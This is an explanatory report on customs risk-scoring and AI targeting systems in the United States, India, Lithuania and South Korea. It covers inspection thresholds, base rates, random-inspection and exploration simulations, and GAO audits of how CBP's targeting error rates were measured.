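In 2025, 61 members responded to a further WCO survey, and the WCO (2026) turned their responses into an online collection of cases in March 2026. The collection contains 91 initiatives from 55 members, according to the WCO's *7th NCP Plenary Meeting*. The cases range from early exploration to full use. Members chose what to submit, so the collection shows what services are trying but not how common each practice is.

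#### United States and India

More is publicly known about why CBP uses AI than about how well it works. A presentation published by APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, lists three uses of AI in the agency's cargo work: finding unusual patterns in trade data, predicting smuggling attempts, and identifying high-risk shipments more accurately than older methods do. To show that AI is more accurate, CBP would need to compare both methods on the same shipments, with the same number of examinations. It could not make this comparison for weapons of mass destruction because it has no past finds to count.

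Vijayakumar (2025), who works on risk management for Indian Customs, describes several specialised models that India has developed in *Technology-centric and Data-Driven Customs Risk Management for Supply Chain Security*. One matches the names of foreign suppliers, which importers type in as free text. It cleans up the entries, compares names and addresses, and assigns a single code to those that probably belong to the same company. Analysts can then see which importers, brokers and ports a supplier deals with.

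This model can be useful without detecting fraud, because it improves the data for both rules and other models. A wrong match, however, could attach one supplier's bad record to another. Vijayakumar also lists possible programs that look for abnormal prices, wrong tariff codes, sudden surges in trade and suspicious X-ray images. Indian Customs has built several of these programs.

#### Lithuania

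Lithuania's DIRVA analyses X-ray images, so it is used after a truck or railway wagon has been scanned. The WTO's *Smarter Screening* explains why the customs service wanted it. When all border posts are open, analysts receive about 1,000 images a day. They have up to 30 minutes to check a train, which can have around 60 wagons, leaving half a minute per wagon. They also used to match each wagon with its customs declaration by hand, and a mistake could send inspectors to the wrong wagon.

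DIRVA first checks whether the image is good enough and, if not, gives the reason for a new scan. It then identifies the type of vehicle, reads its number and finds the matching declaration. Next, it looks for anomalies, gives the vehicle a risk score as a percentage, and draws a box around any object that may be undeclared. Analysts at headquarters see the vehicles in order of risk and decide which ones officers should search. The results of the searches go back into the system for evaluation and further training.

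The project took about two years and cost roughly €2.2 million, including maintenance. The 1,000 images a day measure workload. Judging accuracy would require knowing how often searches confirmed DIRVA's warnings and how often officers found something in vehicles it had ranked low.

#### South Korea

South Korea combines written rules, learned models and random selection in one system. According to Jeong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Risk Management of Korea Customs Service*, the service began AI-based import inspections in 2019. It then developed models for general cargo in 2022, passengers in 2023 and express parcels in 2024. It trains the cargo models on past inspections and automatically feeds new results back into them.

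Some of the models look for risky combinations in the supply chain, such as a particular recipient with a particular type of goods. The wider selection system also uses a company's compliance record and its grade in the trusted-trader programme, so a learned score is only one of several reasons for an inspection.

Combining written rules with a learned model lets officers use the rules to respond to specific warnings while the model ranks the remaining declarations. Countries with simpler software could also do this. More than 90 countries use ASYCUDA, a customs system designed by the United Nations that supports basic rules, and Kim and colleagues intended DATE to build on it.

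South Korea has also used AI since 2020 to clear low-risk import declarations automatically. Jeong presents this as a way to reduce officers' workload, but gives no figures for violations among the cleared goods.

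## Setting the threshold and the share of random inspections

A score, whether from written rules or a learned model, only ranks shipments by risk. The agency must still decide how far down the list its officers should inspect, and whether they should also inspect some shipments near the bottom.

### Starting from capacity

The simplest way to set a threshold is to base it on how many examinations officers can carry out. If they can do 200 a day, the agency sets the threshold at the score that about 200 shipments a day have recently met or exceeded.

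*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) analyses several ways of choosing cases when the number of inspections is limited. One is to wait until all the transactions are in and then take those with the highest scores. Customs officers can do this only for short periods, because containers keep arriving and importers want their goods. A fixed threshold approximates this method, but it produces more holds than officers can handle on busy days and too few to fill their time on quiet ones.

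The number of available officers also changes. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud detection system, used in online retail, that calculates a set of good solutions in advance so that the company can investigate more or fewer cases next month without redesigning the system. A customs service could likewise work out beforehand which threshold suits each staffing level.

### A million shipments

Capacity determines how many shipments officers can examine, but not what they will find. Suppose 1,000,000 shipments arrive and 1,000 of them hold contraband. The system flags 60% of the shipments with contraband (its true positive rate) and 1% of the rest (its false positive rate). The right-hand column of the table applies the same system to a threat present in only one shipment in a million.

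| | Contraband in 1,000 shipments | Contraband in one shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with contraband | 600 | 0.6 |
| Flagged, without contraband | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Total holds | 10,590 | about 10,000 |
| Hit rate | 5.7% | 0.006% |
| Hit rate if officers chose at random | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Missed | 400 | 0.4 |

If 1,000 shipments contain contraband, officers hold 10,590 shipments and find contraband in 600 of them. Picking the same number at random would find about 11. The score therefore finds about 57 times as many as random selection, but 94% of the holds are false alarms and 400 shipments with contraband get through.

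The general formula is:

Hit rate = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In the right-hand column, 0.6 means a 60% chance of flagging the one dangerous shipment. Officers would have to examine about 16,700 flagged shipments for each dangerous one they found. The score is no worse than before and still beats chance by a factor of 60, but the hit rate falls because there are so many innocent shipments. For even half of the flagged shipments to be dangerous, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent shipment in a million, instead of one in a hundred.

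### Weighing the two errors

A low hit rate can be acceptable if a miss does enough harm. In the first column, the 600 finds come with 9,990 false alarms, so the holds as a whole are worthwhile if a miss does at least 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the second column, a miss would have to do about 16,700 times as much harm. Missing a nuclear weapon would clearly do that much harm, unlike missing a carton of untaxed cigarettes.

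These are averages, however, and a threshold concerns the shipments closest to it, which are less likely to contain contraband than those at the top of the list. If p is the probability of a violation, releasing the shipment has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and examining it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Examination is the cheaper choice when:

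p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, officers should examine every shipment with a probability of a violation above 10%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%. If more shipments exceed the threshold than officers can examine, officers should work down from the highest scores, and the shipments they do not reach are a reason to hire more staff.

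The formula works only if the score is a probability. A points total such as the one in ATS is not a probability, and CBP could not convert it into one without records of what past inspections found.

A model can also be trained with a set weight for each type of error, missed false declarations and false alarms. Zhou's *Data mining in customs risk detection with cost-sensitive classification* did this with 30,000 Chinese declarations that officers had inspected, 17% of them false. With both errors weighted equally, a single decision tree found 49% of the false declarations in the test data. Ten boosted trees found about 71%, with 79 false alarms among 7,470 truthful declarations.

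Zhou then raised the weight of a miss from one to nine times that of a false alarm. As the ratio rose, the inspection rate went up and the hit rate went down. The single tree found more of the false declarations with each increase. The boosted trees found more when the ratio went from one to two, but hardly any more between three and nine, although they sent more declarations for inspection. Zhou suggests a much higher ratio for drugs than for general screening.

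The test probably makes detection look easier than it is. Zhou used only inspected declarations, because released ones are recorded as truthful even if they were false. But officers choose which declarations to inspect, and false ones usually make up far less than 17% of all declarations.

### Why some inspections are random

If officers examine only shipments above the threshold, they learn nothing about those below it, so many customs services choose some inspections at random. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement allows this, though it requires members to concentrate their controls on high-risk consignments.

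Agencies can use random inspections to estimate the base rate. The hit rate among flagged shipments would be a biased estimate. In the million-shipment example, it is 5.7%, while the base rate is 0.1%. A random sample avoids this bias, but it has to be large if violations are rare. With a base rate of 2.24%, the share of fraud in DATE's Nigerian test, 10,000 random inspections would find about 224 cases, and the estimate would usually fall between 1.9% and 2.5%. With a base rate of 0.1%, they would find about ten, and the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. If one shipment in a million contained a threat, there would be a 99% chance of finding none. The same sample can help an agency estimate how many violations its score misses.

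Random inspections can also turn up new kinds of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* proposes giving every insurance claim some chance of investigation, so that a model does not learn only from the kinds of claim it already scores as suspicious. Investigators would usually look into the claims with the highest scores and occasionally those with the lowest. Researchers use "exploitation" for choosing the most suspicious cases and "exploration" for choosing cases because the model might learn from them.

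Exploration matters more when concept drift makes an older formula less accurate. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes adversarial drift, in which fraudsters adapt to the controls, from natural drift, in which honest users change their behaviour. In customs, natural drift could come from a new supplier country or a product that did not exist when officers inspected the older goods.

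Drift does not occur in every dataset. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained a model on the earlier part of a fraud dataset and tested it on four later periods. The model's performance did not drop significantly, although the share of fraud varied between 3.1% and 4.3%. The share of fraud can therefore change without a change in its warning signs.

The remaining reason for random inspections is to keep selection unpredictable, as Geourjon and colleagues recommend. In their scheme, trusted traders are sent to the red channel, where goods are physically checked, only by random selection. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body, says that member states must apply controls uniformly so that fraudulent importers can't target entry points with fewer controls. A random draw that covers every port and every trader gives every trader some chance of inspection.

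If every shipment has the same chance of random inspection, a company with 1,000 shipments will face far more inspections than a company with ten, which may be unfair. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) considers the same problem for travellers and concludes that frequent travellers should have a lower chance of inspection each time they come to an inspector's attention if the aim is equal treatment. An agency that varies the chances in this way has to correct for the differences when it estimates the base rate.

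### The simulation on three countries' records

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2023) simulated several years of inspections to estimate what exploration costs and what it brings in. The simulation used records from three unnamed African countries that had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers could look up what an inspection of any declaration would have found.

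| | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013–2016 | 2013–2017 | 2015–2019 |
| Imports | 420,000 | 1.93 million | 4.17 million |
| Importers | 41,000 | 165,000 | 133,000 |
| Share fraudulent | 1.6% | 4.1% | 8.2% |

The simulated system started with one month of inspection results. Each week it received new declarations, selected which to inspect, received results only for those, and retrained its model. It selected every declaration at first, then cut the inspection rate by ten percentage points a week until the rate reached 10%.

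In the score-only version, DATE, which ranks declarations by patterns in past fraud, chose all the inspections. In the mixed versions, it chose nine tenths of them and an exploration method chose the other tenth, or 1% of all declarations. The researchers tried four such methods:

- Random selection.
- BADGE, which picks declarations that the model is unsure about and that differ from one another.
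- bATE, which does the same but favours declarations that could bring in more duty.
- gATE, which uses bATE while DATE is performing well on recent data and otherwise selects at random.

To measure how unsure the model is, bATE uses this formula, in which y is the predicted probability of fraud:

Uncertainty = 1 − 1.8 × |y − 0.5|

A declaration with a probability of 0.5 gets the maximum value of 1, and one with a probability of 0.95 gets 0.19. The value never falls below 0.1, so even a declaration with a probability near 0 or 1 can be selected.

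The next table gives the extra duty each version found as a share of what a perfect selection of the same size would have found. The figures are averages over the last 13 weeks.

| Selection method | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| 90% score, 10% random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| 90% score, 10% BADGE | 61.8% | 84.5% | 57.7% |
| 90% score, 10% bATE | 61.3% | 84.6% | 57.6% |
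| 90% score, 10% gATE | 60.8% | 83.7% | 57.5% |
| Random only | 7.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

In countries M and N, the score-only system worked well throughout, and exploration made little difference. In country T, the score-only system deteriorated until it was finding only slightly more than random selection did, even though its training data kept growing. With a tenth of inspections used for exploration, it found more than three times as much. The randomly chosen declarations could themselves account for only about 1% of the revenue, so nearly all of the improvement came from training the model on them.

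Trade in country T had changed a great deal. For one group of goods, two countries had supplied most of the imports in 2015, but from 2017 a third country quickly replaced them. The score-only system did not inspect enough unfamiliar declarations to detect such changes. Over the whole simulation, it selected 410,949 items from 1,392 importers, about 1% of the country's total. The mixed system inspected the same number of items. It chose 41,100 through exploration, from 8,744 importers, and then the other 369,849 by score, from 7,944 importers. Exploration thus also widened the range of importers that the score flagged as suspicious. The mixed system had a higher hit rate and found more revenue per item.

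When exploration made up a tenth of the inspections, random selection did almost as well as the more elaborate methods. That is a good reason to prefer random selection, since it also yields an estimate of the base rate and is harder to predict. When all the inspections were exploratory, the elaborate methods did much better than random selection, but even the best of them did much worse than the score-only system in countries M and N.

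### The limits of past records

A simulation can replay what traders declared, but it cannot show how they would have reacted to fewer inspections. The traders in these records expected an inspection almost every time. If they knew that officers would check only one declaration in ten, some might cheat more often or in different ways. The records therefore contain natural drift, but no adversarial drift in response to the simulated system. The simulation also cannot measure whether random inspections deter fraud, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

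It also assumes that every inspection result is correct and available in time for that week's retraining, but officers overlook things and disputes take time to settle. An error could also be in the opposite direction. Geourjon and colleagues expect officers with fewer inspections to do each one better, and if so, they would find fraud that the old records list as honest trade.

Few countries have records like these. A country that inspects 5% of its imports has results to replay for only that 5%. A live comparison would avoid this problem, but it would require running two selection systems in parallel, and Geourjon and colleagues say that most countries' clearance software does not allow this.

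### ADAPT and the size of the random share

The researchers chose the one-tenth share used in the simulation, but the best share varies by country. When they tested other shares, 1% worked best in country M and 30% in country T after 120 weeks. An agency cannot know its best share in advance, because that depends on how much its trade is about to change.

In 2021, Mai and others from the same team proposed a method called ADAPT (Adaptive Drift-Aware and Performance Tuning), which resets the share every week using two signals. The first measures drift. ADAPT describes each declaration with 16 numbers and compares the new declarations with those of the previous four weeks. It calculates the least amount of "work" needed to turn one set into the other, as if they were two piles of earth, and divides this by an upper limit:

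Drift score = distance between the old and new declarations ÷ largest possible distance

The drift score lies between 0 and 1. ADAPT then limits the exploration share to values within 25 percentage points of that score. If the score is 0.2, for example, the share can be anywhere from 0 to 45%.

The other signal is past performance. ADAPT has 21 possible shares, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and gives each a probability of being chosen. If the hit rate after using a share is good compared with earlier weeks, that share becomes more likely to be chosen again. This is a way to solve a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to work out which slot machine pays best while playing them.

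The researchers tested ADAPT on records from countries M, N and T and a fourth African country, C. The table shows the extra duty found in the last six months, again as a share of the maximum. The last column gives the result for the best fixed share, which an agency could have identified only afterwards.

| Country | Score only | ADAPT | Best fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 28.8% | 36.6% | 37.7% (20% exploration) |
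| T | 10.9% | 56.5% | 64.4% (10% exploration) |
| M | 96.6% | 88.6% | 96.6% (no exploration) |
| N | 77.6% | 75.0% | 77.6% (no exploration) |

In countries M and N, where the score would have worked well alone, ADAPT cost eight and nearly three percentage points of revenue, respectively. In country T, it prevented a collapse. It was especially useful with new importers there, where it found 13.2% of the available revenue, compared with 1.1% for the score-only system.

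These figures are less favourable to exploration than those from the earlier simulation, in which exploration did not worsen results in countries M and N. The two studies are not directly comparable, partly because the ADAPT test inspected only 2% of country M's declarations. The best exploration share for country T was 10% in the ADAPT test and 30% in the earlier one. Both studies support some exploration where trade is changing, but neither gives a percentage that another country could simply adopt.

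The drift score is also an imperfect guide. In country T, the score-only system tended to perform worse when drift was high (correlation −0.55), but the link was weaker in country C (−0.23). Countries C and N ended up with similar drift scores of about 0.2, yet exploration helped in C but not in N. This is probably because ADAPT measures changes in what people import, which do not always change the warning signs of fraud.

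### Do random checks waste officers' time?

Many people in customs have a low opinion of random inspection. The WCO's *Risk Management Guide* (2003) says that traditional controls based on percentages and random selection "fall a long way short" of what customs services need. *Perspective on risk management systems for Customs administrations* (Thibedeau, 2019) calls random assignment "simply not effective". Thibedeau has a commercial interest because he heads a company that sells risk management systems, but the simulation results support him if random selection is the main method. Random selection found only about a tenth of the available revenue, because officers who inspect a tenth of all goods at random will find roughly a tenth of the fraud.

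Choosing only a small share of inspections at random loses fewer finds. Suppose the agency in the million-shipment example keeps its total at 10,590 examinations but chooses a tenth of them at random. It would have to give up examining the 1,059 flagged shipments with the lowest scores. If these were as likely to contain contraband as the other flagged shipments, the agency would lose about 60 of its 600 finds and gain one from the random draw. The actual loss should be smaller, because the lowest-scoring flagged shipments are usually the least likely to contain contraband. But the agency would still miss some contraband it would otherwise have found, and some innocent importers would pay for delays that nothing in their data justified.

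In return, random inspections give the agency information that its score cannot provide. Thibedeau's own system, for example, raises a rule's points when an inspection prompted by that rule finds something, and lowers them when it finds nothing. This can correct a bad rule, but it cannot show that a rule is missing, because goods that match no rule are not inspected.

The objection to random inspections is strongest for very rare threats. If officers randomly examined 1% of all shipments, they would have only a 1% chance of catching a single weapon among a million shipments, and they would learn almost nothing about the risk if they didn't find one. Random inspections are much better suited to common violations such as undervaluation, where a few thousand inspections can produce enough cases to measure the problem and retrain a model.

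## Measuring how often the score is wrong

Random inspections can also show how often the score is wrong. CBP judges its maritime weight set by the true positive rate and the false positive rate. It calculates both from examined shipments only, which can make them very misleading.

### The two rates as CBP uses them

GAO gave CBP's definitions in its 2012 audit. As formulas, they are:

True positive rate = high-risk shipments in which officers found a threat ÷ all examined shipments in which they found a threat

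False positive rate = high-risk shipments in which officers found no threat ÷ all examined shipments in which they found no threat

The true positive rate should be high and the false positive rate low. If the two are equal, the score does no better than picking shipments at random, because it flags the same share of dangerous shipments as of harmless ones.

These rates are easy to confuse with the hit rate. The summary in GAO's audit describes the two measures as the percentages of high-risk shipments that do and do not contain a threat. Those percentages would add up to 100%, but the rates CBP calculated were 6.3% and 3.6%. In the million-shipment example, the system has a true positive rate of 60% but a hit rate of only 5.7%, so confusing the two would change the verdict on the system.

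Ideally, both rates would cover all shipments, but CBP knows the contents only of those it has examined. If an agency examines only flagged shipments, all its finds come from flagged shipments, so its measured true positive rate is 100%, even if it flags shipments by tossing a coin. Its measured false positive rate is also 100%, however good the score is.

### Correcting the rates with a random sample

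Suppose officers in the million-shipment example examine all 10,590 flagged shipments and find contraband in 600. They also examine a random 1% of the other 989,410 shipments, or about 9,900. The score missed 400 shipments with contraband, so the random inspections should find about four of them.

CBP's formula would give a true positive rate of 600 ÷ 604, or 99%. The formula goes wrong because officers looked at every flagged shipment but at only one in 100 of the rest. To correct for this, the agency can count each random find 100 times:

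Estimated true positive rate = F ÷ (F + R ÷ s)

The formula F ÷ (F + R ÷ s) estimates the share of violations that the score flags. F is the number of finds among flagged shipments, R is the number of finds in a random sample of unflagged shipments, and s is the fraction of unflagged shipments sampled. With 600 finds among flagged shipments and 4 in a 1% sample of the rest, the estimate is 600 ÷ (600 + 4 ÷ 0.01), or 60%.

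The false positive rate needs the same correction. Officers find nothing in 9,990 flagged shipments and in about 9,890 of the randomly selected ones, so CBP's formula gives 50%. The 9,890 represent about 989,000 shipments, so the corrected rate is 1%.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examined shipments, unweighted | 99% | 50% |
| Random sample weighted by 100 | 60% | 1% |
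| Actual rate | 60% | 1% |

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate rests on only four finds. One more would lower the estimated true positive rate to 55%, and one fewer would raise it to 67%. With four finds, an agency could say with 95% confidence only that the score missed between about 110 and 1,020 shipments, which puts the true positive rate between 37% and 85%. The sample also has a nearly 2% chance of containing no contraband, which would make the score appear perfect.

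If officers examined 10% of the unflagged shipments, they would find about 40 misses and could narrow the range to between 52% and 68%. But this would take almost 99,000 extra examinations, more than nine times as many as the score requires. Combining smaller samples from several years would take fewer examinations each year, provided that neither the score nor the smuggling changed much over that period.

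CBP's random selection programme has been large enough to measure common violations. CBP planned to select 30,000 shipments in fiscal year 2006, according to GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006). At the example's base rate of 0.1%, 30,000 shipments drawn from all cargo would include about 30 with contraband. If the score had flagged 18 of those, the range for its true positive rate would be roughly 41% to 77%. Even a sample this large would be of little use for a one-in-a-million threat.

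### What GAO found in 2004 and 2006

CBP originally designed ATS to find drugs and added terrorism rules in August 2002, less than a year after the September 11 attacks. Officials told GAO that they had to "implement and amend", meaning they used the rules at once and expected to fix them later. *Homeland Security* (Stana, 2004), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that CBP had consulted few outsiders about the rules and had not adequately tested them. CBP inspected some containers at random, but GAO found flaws in how it did so.

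ABC News ran the only known simulated tests at that time. It shipped depleted uranium to the United States in a container in 2002 and again in 2003 to imitate the smuggling of weapons material. CBP targeted the container both times, but the scan showed no anomaly and officers did not open it. Each case would have counted as a false alarm in CBP's statistics, even though the targeting was right and the examination missed the uranium.

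In response to GAO's criticism, CBP hired a consulting firm to review ATS. The reviewers praised the targeting staff and the use of several layers of security, but could not judge how effective ATS was because CBP lacked the systems needed to test it. By March 2006, CBP still had no performance measures or programme of simulated tests, and it could not compare its random inspections with its targeted ones. It had missed about half the deadlines in its plan for acting on the review. Officials attributed delays in developing the measures and the test system partly to the time needed to get the consultants security clearances and office space.

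CBP also asked targeters to suggest improvements. It received 20 suggestions for the part of ATS that targets sea containers, including some about fonts and the size of an icon. Headquarters did not take the small number as a sign that the rules were accurate. Targeters are poorly placed to notice misses, because a shipment scored as low-risk and released without inspection gives them no evidence of an error.

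CBP officials reasonably told GAO that finding nothing in an examination does not prove that a rule is bad, because the rule may describe an event that hardly ever happens. But officials could defend a useless rule the same way. To distinguish a useless rule from one that describes a rare event, an agency needs another test, such as simulated shipments or finds that resemble the threat.

CBP eventually tried both. By May 2007 it had run about 26,000 mock shipments through ATS and changed some of the information in the system. Such tests can show whether the rules respond as their designers intended, but not whether real smugglers' shipments look like the invented ones.

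### Proxy positives

In April 2006 the consultants delivered a method for calculating the two rates. They first had to deal with a lack of real cases. CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a container, so the true positive rate would have been zero divided by zero.

The weight set was assessed using "proxy positives", shipments containing signs of materials or behaviour believed to resemble those of a terrorist shipment in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. GAO noted that nobody could validate these proxies without a real case to compare them with. In August 2006 it accepted the method as sufficient for assessing the weight set and providing a baseline, but said that CBP should interpret the results cautiously.

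The choice of proxies can change the measured accuracy of a score even if the score stays the same. In an invented example, officers find 100 proxy positives, and ATS had flagged ten of them, or 10%. Analysts then tighten the definition and discard 60 of the finds, including two that ATS had flagged. The rate doubles to eight out of 40, or 20%, although no rule in ATS has changed.

After 2011, CBP set up working groups to define "national security" for the weight set and to revise its definitions of threats to match. Better definitions would make the measure more relevant but make new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

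### The 2012 audit

CBP launched its new weight set in January 2011 without testing its accuracy. It first calculated the new version's error rates in the summer of 2012, 18 months later, although its plan called for regular assessments and officials said these should be quarterly. By then it had decided to hold a conference on the next update. Officials said staff had not been consistently available for assessments since the consultants' contract ended in July 2011.

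The results covered the period from summer 2011 to spring 2012. Of the examined shipments in which officers had found a potential threat, ATS had classed 6.3% as high risk and the other 93.7% as medium or low risk. Of the examined shipments without a threat, it had classed 3.6% as high risk. A shipment with a threat was therefore only about 1.75 times as likely to have a high-risk score as one without, compared with 60 times in the million-shipment example.

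These figures don't show how well ATS would detect a weapon, because the threats were proxies and the measure depends on which other shipments CBP examined. CBP scanned 4.13% of arriving containers in fiscal year 2011, while ATS classed less than 1% of shipments as high risk in those years, according to GAO. Targeters chose many of the additional containers themselves, and some ports scanned others at fixed intervals regardless of risk. CBP's rate was far below 99% because most of the finds came from shipments that ATS had not classed as high risk.

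Even so, 6.3% is probably too high. Officers are supposed to examine nearly all high-risk shipments, so CBP's count should include most of the threats that ATS flagged, but it leaves out every threat in the many low-risk shipments that nobody examined. The false positive rate of 3.6% is too high for the same reason. The rate across all cargo must have been below about 1%, because ATS classed less than 1% of shipments as high risk and nearly all of those were presumably harmless.

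CBP's measure also creates a bad incentive. If ATS flags six threats and targeters find another 94 on their own initiative, the true positive rate is 6%. If the targeters examine fewer shipments and find only 47, the rate rises to 11%, and CBP would look better at targeting even though it had caught fewer threats.

The old weight set had a true positive rate of about 20% in 2009 and 2010, while the new set's rate was generally below 10%. GAO concluded that the rates could not be meaningfully compared because CBP had changed how it calculated them, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that the update made targeting worse. The number of examinations that targeters chose may also have affected the rate. CBP missed its scanning target in 2008, planned more of these examinations in response, and exceeded the target in each of the next three years.

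GAO recommended calculating the expected rates for each candidate version and comparing them with the existing version's rates. This is better than estimating workload alone, as CBP had done, but a comparison based on old examination records is biased towards the existing version. Officers examined the shipments that version flagged, so the records include the threats they found. They did not examine most of the shipments that only the new version would have flagged, so any threats in those are missing from the records. A fair comparison would need random inspections, or a trial in which officers examined the shipments each version selected.

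### After 2012

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) accepted GAO's recommendations and expected to act on both by September 2013. In May 2015, CBP introduced a procedure for comparing versions and reviewing weak results. GAO then considered the matter settled, but its public account omits the performance target and any later results. The 6.3% from 2011 and 2012 therefore remains the most recent public figure for the accuracy of the maritime security score.

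In a 2015 audit, GAO found that CBP's data overstated the number of high-risk shipments. Such mistakes also affect the error rates, because both formulas depend on knowing which shipments ATS flagged and what officers found.

In January 2025, GAO found that DHS had not fully assessed whether its overall approach to maritime cargo security worked. The relevant plan listed five activities, none with a numerical target. GAO addressed its recommendations to the Coast Guard, which leads this planning. It did not test the accuracy of ATS.

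CBP has had numerical targets for its scanning equipment since 2015, including the inspection of 100% of high-risk commercial vehicles and containers. But GAO found in September 2025 that CBP had not clearly defined this target. Even a clear result of 100% would show only that officers had followed the score, not whether shipments with low scores contained threats.

### Audits of other screening systems

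The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has scored imported food with a tool called PREDICT since 2011. Like ATS, PREDICT applies rules to data about each shipment. The FDA physically examines only about 1% of imported food each year, so it has the same difficulty measuring misses.

GAO's *Imported Food Safety* (2016) compared scores with outcomes in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. Food with a higher score was more likely to be examined and more likely to violate safety or labelling rules. The first result shows that inspectors followed the score. The second is evidence that the score can rank food by risk. GAO could not establish as much for ATS.

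A score can rank shipments correctly and still miss most violations. Suppose 8% of 20,000 high-scoring shipments violate the rules, compared with 1% of 980,000 low-scoring ones. The high-scoring shipments are eight times as likely to violate the rules, but they account for only 1,600 of the 11,400 violations, a true positive rate of 14%.

The FDA had also evaluated PREDICT in 2013 and made 24 recommendations. By the time GAO reported, the FDA had fully carried out 15, partly carried out six and not begun three. It later started building a way to test new rules on live data before relying on them. Automatic clearance expanded after the FDA connected to CBP's new import system. In 2014, 26% of entries received an automatic "may proceed". In 2016, 62% of entry lines, the individual products within an entry, did. As the software clears more food automatically, the FDA has a greater need to know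 about violations among low-scoring products.

For some programmes, auditors could not compare scores with outcomes. *IPR Enforcement Efforts Need Improvement, CBP Told*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises an audit of CBP's work against counterfeit goods. CBP had no data on how it had identified 99% of its intellectual property seizures. It therefore could not tell whether a targeting rule, an officer's hunch or a tip-off had led to those seizures, and had little basis for deciding which rules to keep.

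Traveller screening has had similar gaps. CBP counted about 22,000 high-risk air travellers stopped by its pre-departure programmes in fiscal year 2015, according to FedScoop's *Pre-flight screening programs need better metrics, baselines*. GAO found that CBP had not set measures and baselines for judging these programmes. To calculate error rates, CBP would also need to know how many of the 22,000 really posed a risk and how many dangerous travellers it had let through.

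### Where the errors come from

An error rate shows how often a score is wrong but not why. The causes fall into four groups, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of error | Possible false alarm | Possible miss | Ways to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | A clerical mistake adds points | A false entry removes a warning sign | Compare filings with other records and with the goods |
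| Wrong name matches | A company shares a name with a known violator | One violator appears under several identities | Check matches by hand and use common identification numbers |
| Stale rules | A rule penalises trade that has become normal | No rule covers a new kind of violation | Inspect at random and test rules regularly |
| Faulty inspections | An officer overlooks contraband in a flagged shipment | An officer clears an unflagged shipment that contains contraband | Repeat some inspections and run covert tests |

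Faulty inspections differ from the other three because the score may have been right. They put errors in the record the agency uses to judge the score.

#### Wrong or missing data

Importers file security data for nearly all cargo bound for the United States, but GAO found that carriers and others had submitted the required filing for only about 68% to 80% of shipments that just pass through. GAO could not calculate a rate for stowage plans because CBP tracked them only day by day. CBP officials believed that carriers submitted nearly all the required plans, since targeters contact carriers when one is missing.

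In 2004, shippers could revise a manifest up to 60 days after the container had arrived. An agency that tests its score on the revised manifests will overestimate how well the score worked when officers had only the original versions.

Agencies can also look for the companies that supply bad data. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Balancing Risk and Time*, Rajane, Bindewald and colleagues describe a model that helps the FDA decide which customs brokers to evaluate. They trained it on 2,268 brokers, using past evaluations and corrections FDA staff had made to filings. Given one broker who will fail an evaluation and one who will pass, the model ranks the failing one as riskier about 81% of the time.

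The FDA used to evaluate brokers every four years. The new method combines predicted risk with the time since the last evaluation, so even a low-risk broker eventually reaches the top of the list. Like random inspection, this gives the agency some information about cases with low predicted risk.

#### Wrong name matches

Name matching can wrongly link an innocent importer to a violator with a similar name if the matching rule is too loose, or treat two spellings of the same company as separate firms if the rule is too strict.

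Identification numbers help only if each company has just one. The Institute of Food Technologists' *Improving the Safety of Imported Food* reports that neither CBP nor the FDA gave companies unique numbers, and that a firm could acquire several over time. Shipments from a manufacturer with past violations could therefore escape review. The error also affects models trained on these records, because each number is linked to only part of the company's history.

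#### Stale rules

A rule can become outdated when trade changes, and so can the facts it relies on. For example, CBP's trusted-trader programme lowers its members' scores on the assumption that they remain secure. About 4% of members were involved in at least one cargo security incident in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT Enforcement Needs Improvement, Report Finds*. Nearly half of the cases involving members concerned drugs.

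Most members thus had no known incidents, which supports giving them some credit. The danger is that a member keeps the credit after the facts have changed. In January 2026, GAO described a member that had dozens of further incidents before CBP suspended it two years later. Unless other rules outweighed its membership, ATS would have kept treating that company's shipments as safer than a non-member's.

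#### Faulty inspections and records

Officers may miss a violation, record it badly or conceal it. *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), by the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that CBP's inspectors were still using a 1999 guide to drug searches and relied on their own judgment about how much cargo to search for weapons. It also found inconsistencies in what they entered in ATS.

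The inspector general also checked 391 shipments with high-risk scores. For 57 of them, CBP could not produce documents showing that officers had examined the shipment or properly waived the examination. All but nine of these cases dated from before CBP tightened its policy in May 2007. Officers may still have examined some of these shipments, but without the documents an analyst has no result to use.

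DHS OIG (2015) found similar problems in rail cargo. Officers did not always select shipments by the mandatory ATS criteria, use the required radiation detectors or record their results, and some did not know the correct criteria. Error rates from these inspections would reflect both the official score and whatever officers used instead.

Treasury OIG's *CBP Needs to Improve Its Accountability of Merchandise Transported In Bond* (2026) concerns goods that travel within the United States before the importer has paid duty. In an earlier audit, CBP staff could not adequately explain how they identified overdue shipments in their own system, and CBP and Treasury OIG could not agree on how many shipments were unaccounted for.

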